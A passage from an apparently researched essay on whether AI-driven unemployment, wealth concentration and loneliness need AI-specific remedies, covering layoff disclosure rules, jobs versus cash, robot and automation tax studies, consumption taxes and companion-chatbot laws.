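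Anonymous reports accusing neighbours of working while claiming benefits also rose, from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and most of the later ones were unfounded. Election turnout stayed above 90 percent, but voting was compulsory.

These figures concern unemployment and poverty, not isolation. The villagers had neighbours at home all day, so they had people to organise with. Unemployment also doesn't always make people passive. Jahoda and colleagues note that political hostility eased in Marienthal while it was growing in Germany. A better test would be to follow people who keep their jobs but become more isolated, and see whether they leave their unions or stop voting.

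### Whether the same people are affected

If the three effects had the same specific cause, they might belong together even without links between them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) groups mass unemployment with concentrated power because both can arise without anyone intending them. But it also puts the loss of a shared sense of what is true in that group, and it has no separate entry for loneliness. The group is too broad to show that wealth, work and isolation form a category.

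Kulveit and colleagues suggest a more specific cause, which is that machines are becoming competitive alternatives to people in almost every role, including as companions. An employer might choose AI over a clerk, and the clerk's friend might choose its company over the clerk's, because it is cheap and always available. This connects work with isolation quite well, but it explains the recent growth in wealth less well, because the richest households gained mainly because shares they already owned rose in price.

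The links from job loss also predate AI. Marienthal's factory closed around 1930, and oil states have been able to neglect their citizens for decades. These cases support the claim that the three effects strengthen one another, but they don't show that AI's harms are new, since a depression could set off the same chain of effects. AI would add something new if it made the loss of work permanent, because employers need people again after a depression.

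For now, the effects may fall on largely different people. The best evidence on isolation comes from people who use AI, many of them for practical tasks, while the clearest signs of harm to employment are among young people whom employers didn't hire. Suppose that out of 1,000 young adults, AI has kept 50 out of work and 300 use it for company. If the two were unrelated, about 15 people would be in both groups. A much larger overlap would suggest that the effects are connected, although unemployed people might also use chatbots more only because they have more time. Researchers would have to ask the same people about their work and their chatbot use, and follow them long enough to see which changed first.

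## Whether the remedies must be aimed at AI

Suppose two claims clerks lose their jobs, one because her employer bought an AI system and the other because his employer moved its claims office abroad. Both have rent to pay and need new work. If the same remedy would help each of them most, the first clerk's loss fails the remedy test, and a separate category for AI's harms would do little for her.

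Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that existing tools are enough. Most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and welfare states already have ways to support people without wages. He thinks these will work however much unemployment AI causes, and that productive technology makes such support easier to provide. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, expects workers to gain from AI if the balance of power between them and employers is restored, whatever the details of AI policy.

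General remedies have the advantage that policymakers can adopt them without first establishing what caused the harm. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

### Proving that AI took the job

The US programme Trade Adjustment Assistance offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to workers displaced by foreign trade, but officials first had to agree that trade had caused the job loss. It stopped taking new cases in 2022. A version for AI would need similar proof that AI was the cause, and employers hold most of that evidence.

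New York was the first state to ask employers whether AI played a part in their layoffs. An employer who ticks the box for technology on the state's layoff form must then specify whether the technology was AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*. The National Law Review reported that no employer ticked the box in roughly the first year. If the state had paid extra benefits only to people whose employers ticked it, nobody would have received any. Taxing employers who tick the box would give them even more reason to leave it empty, while a subsidy might encourage them to blame AI wrongly, as some already seem to do for investors. The state also could not use the form to identify Irene Chang, because it covers only layoffs.

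In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, that would count lost hiring too. Large companies and federal agencies would have to report every quarter how many people they had laid off and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of AI. The figures would still come from the employers themselves. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

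### Cash or jobs

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants a general remedy other than cash. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) criticises universal basic income, which would pay everyone the same amount whether or not they work. He also criticises newer plans for a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend. He accepts that the state should share the gains if AI makes a few people enormously rich. But he thinks equal payments would use up money needed to create jobs and would neglect the purpose and companionship people get from work.

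He would make full employment the goal instead. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in care, education and public services. When jobs are plentiful, he argues, workers can choose between offers and demand better pay, so even those the state doesn't employ benefit.

Sperling's precedent is the New Deal. US unemployment was 24.9 percent in 1933, and Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques could be much cheaper than running work programmes, but he chose the programmes. Sperling cites data showing that people who joined one of these, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. The data don't show how they would have done with the same money and no job. The recent job guarantee in Marienthal is better evidence that a job can improve well-being, but it didn't compare jobs with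 equally generous cash payments either.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, cite a finding that if labour loses its economic value, tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't consider when deciding whether to work. Company could be one such benefit, since a clerk who stays at home may consider her own loneliness but not that of the colleague who used to eat lunch with her.

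Sperling's jobs would suit both clerks equally well, so AI matters mainly as a source of money. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), by Congressman Greg Casar in The American Prospect, proposes taxing AI to pay for a mass employment programme. Michel objects in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that even a 100 percent tax wouldn't cover the current federal deficit, and that very high rates would drive AI development abroad. The first objection depends on the industry's size, and if AI did enough work to cause the depression Casar fears, there would presumably be far more income to tax.

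### The case against taxing one kind of machine

Many economists would object to any tax on AI because of a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It holds that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the inputs firms use in production, even if it needs money and has no perfect way to raise it.

Take an insurer that can handle a claim for $10 with AI or $12 with a clerk. If the state charges $3 for each claim handled by AI, the insurer goes back to the clerk. The state collects nothing, and each claim costs $2 more than necessary. It could instead have let the insurer use AI, taxed the people who gained the $2, and given some of the money to the clerk. (This assumes that she can find other work worth about $12.)

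While people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on taxes on computing hardware or robots, because such taxes discourage investment. They see more merit in taxing AI services that people buy for themselves. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces, would then exempt businesses. Someone who pays for an AI companion would be taxed much like someone who buys a cinema ticket, and the state could collect the money through an ordinary sales tax.

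They make an exception for economic rents, which are profits above what was needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would have built a data centre for an 8 percent return but earn 20 percent because they lack competition, the state can tax the extra 12 points without deterring them. In practice, a high return may just be the reward for a risk that paid off. The same principle applies to an AI company, a railway and an owner of city land, so AI wealth that comes from market power doesn't need a separate remedy.

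### How large a robot tax should be

The theorem assumes that a government can tax each kind of work at its own rate. Real income taxes are the same for a clerk who earns $800 in 40 hours and a consultant who earns $800 in ten. That limits how much the state can help the clerk, because if it tops up the pay of everyone who earns $800, a consultant who works longer hours may cut her week to ten to collect the money too.

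A robot tax can reduce this problem by narrowing the gap in hourly pay. If the clerk's wage rises from $20 to $22 and the consultant's falls from $80 to $76, the consultant needs almost 12 hours to match the clerk's weekly earnings. Working just enough to earn the clerk's income becomes less attractive to the consultant, so the state can be more generous to clerks.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, calculated how large a tax on robots should be. They define a robot as anything that replaces routine workers and makes other workers more productive, which would include a good deal of software. In their 2020 revision, the best tax rate is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next decade, 0.6 percent in the third and zero after that.

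The robot tax ends because it is meant to help people who chose routine work before machines could do it and are now too old to switch. Younger people can still choose other work, and generous support for routine workers would give them less reason to train for it. Rebelo and colleagues also reject Bill Gates's argument that robots should be taxed to replace the income tax that displaced workers used to pay, because automation raises total tax revenue in their model.

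But the tax can end only if there is other work people can train for. In the model, machines eventually do all the routine work and everyone moves into jobs that machines make more valuable. People who hold the difference-in-kind view expect AI to learn those jobs too. If they are right, the calculation can't be used to determine when a tax should end.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how machines replace people. They mainly need to know how robots change wages at different levels of income, which they take from Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on industrial robots. Their April 2022 draft put the best tax at 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The published range is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*

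The same method gives a tax on imports of 0.03 to 0.11 percent. Chinese imports and robots have affected US wages by similar amounts, but robots are a much smaller part of the economy, so each dollar spent on them widens pay gaps more. Costinot and Werning also show that the best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then has less effect on inequality. Their reasoning justifies a small tax on anything that widens pay gaps, but the size depends on evidence about wages, which nobody yet has for AI.

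### Tax systems that favour machines

A larger tax can make sense where the tax system already encourages firms to automate. For example, a clerk might do a task for $75 that a machine could do for $90. If taxes raise the employer's cost to $100 for the clerk and $95 for the machine, the employer will choose the machine, even though it uses more resources.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. It taxed equipment and software at about 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. They calculated that the best rates would be 18.22 percent on labour and 26.65 percent on capital. With those rates, no special tax on automation would be needed. They recommend one only if politicians can't fix the rest of the system:

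| Reform | Automation tax | Change in employment | Change in labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on labour and capital | None | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
| Other taxes unchanged | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Capital tax cut from 10% to 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

Under the 10.15 percent automation tax, a firm replaces people at a task only if doing so cuts its costs by more than that. The tax therefore prevents automation that saves very little but still eliminates somebody's job, and does not stop firms from using the most productive machines.

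Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects to higher taxes on automation because a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine can do other useful work. That is a good objection if she soon finds such work. But after US factories bought robots, employment fell in the places most exposed to them.

Congress has since cut taxes on machines further. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 tax law reduced the effective tax rate on new corporate investment in equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent, and in packaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. The report uses a different method from Acemoglu and colleagues, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs. Lawmakers could undo the bias toward capital by raising taxes on capital and lowering them on wages, without mentioning AI.

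*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers a different reason for taxing automation. When one of ten firms replaces a worker, she has less to spend at all ten. If that costs them $1,000 in total, the firm that replaced her loses $100 and its rivals lose $900, so a tax of $900 would make it bear the full cost of its decision. This cost would disappear if shareholders and customers spent the savings at the same firms. The best tax also shrinks as displaced workers find new jobs, so a government that achieved full employment another way would have little use for it.

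### If wages no longer fund the state

All these remedies cost money, and governments get much of their revenue from taxing wages. If workers receive 53 percent of national income, a 30 percent tax on wages raises about 16 percent of national income. If they receive 10 percent, even a 50 percent tax raises only 5 percent. Bruenig's welfare state would then need another source of revenue just when more people depended on it.

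Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first. They show that a constant 25 percent tax on everything people buy is equivalent to a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-off 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Under either system, $100 from this week's pay or an old fortune buys $80 worth of goods. If the state shares the revenue equally, people who spend little get back more than they pay. But a founder who keeps her shares to control her company pays nothing on them until she sells some and spends the money. A consumption tax would therefore do little to reduce the power that comes with wealth.

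They also see a use for the public funds that Sperling dislikes. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would work as insurance, because the shares would pay most if AI transformed the economy, which is when taxes on wages would raise least.

Korinek and Lockwood make a tax on AI itself the main source of revenue only in their most distant scenario, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's output and use a growing part of it for their own purposes. People never consume that part, so a consumption tax would miss it. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting, since taxing too much leaves less capital to grow and taxing too little leaves people today worse off than necessary. In a simple version, the best tax is about 4 percent of the systems' capital a year, the rate at which people are commonly estimated to discount the future. This remedy would have to be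 aimed at AI, because earlier machines such as power looms did not use output for their own purposes.

### Steering AI towards helping workers

Governments could also try to influence the kind of AI that companies build. The blog Conversable Economist describes a February 2026 proposal by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson for "pro-worker" AI, which would make human expertise more valuable by extending what workers can do. They argue that AI is often better suited to this than to replacing people, because a system that works alone has to be right almost every time, while a tool such as a stethoscope can help a doctor without being infallible. This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

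One proposed remedy is for the state to use incentives, as it has before. A 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to get US hospitals to adopt electronic health records, and in less than a decade the share that had them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all. But that law only had to get hospitals to adopt a product. The same language model can help one clerk and replace another, so a subsidy for buying it could pay for both uses.

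They also say that the tax code favors machinery over training. Congressional Research Service figures suggest otherwise for skills useful only at one firm, since corporate investment in those skills is taxed at 1.8 percent, a lower rate than equipment investment. If training raises a worker's pay, however, the worker also pays tax on the increase.

Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on the blunter method of taxing technologies that replace labour, which gives inventors more reason to develop ones that assist it. This can be worthwhile when other ways of redistributing income are costly. It stops working once machines have taken away most of labour's value, because making workers a little more productive no longer helps them much. Steering innovation this way is aimed at AI, but it is useful only while AI, like earlier technologies, still leaves people with valuable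 work.

### Rules for companions and help for lonely people

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is aimed specifically at AI companions. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also remind that user, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

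Most of this is about suicide and deception, not isolation. An earlier draft would have banned unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but legislators removed that provision. The reminders aren't unique to AI. In the same month, Newsom signed AB 56, which was due to require social media platforms, from January 2027, to show minors a health warning when they first log on each day, again after three hours and hourly after that.

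Rules written for social media can miss chatbots. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The law applies to services that let two or more users interact, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. A teenager who loses her social media account could replace it with an AI companion. Lawmakers who want to prevent that need a rule that covers chatbots.

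The best case for a rule aimed specifically at AI concerns flattery, because agreeable chatbots, compared with neutral ones, left people slightly less satisfied with human company. Television has no equivalent feature to regulate, so this harm comes closer than the others to requiring a remedy aimed at AI. Legislators would still have to define how flattery differs from kindness.

A rule about how AI companions talk also wouldn't help a woman who asks ChatGPT for recipes instead of phoning her father. Measures against loneliness in general might. Japan's law on loneliness and isolation, in force since April 2024, isn't limited to any technology. A university could also pair up new students to text each other, which eased loneliness more than a chatbot did in the Canadian trial. It wouldn't need to know whether AI, online lectures or moving to a new city had made them lonely.
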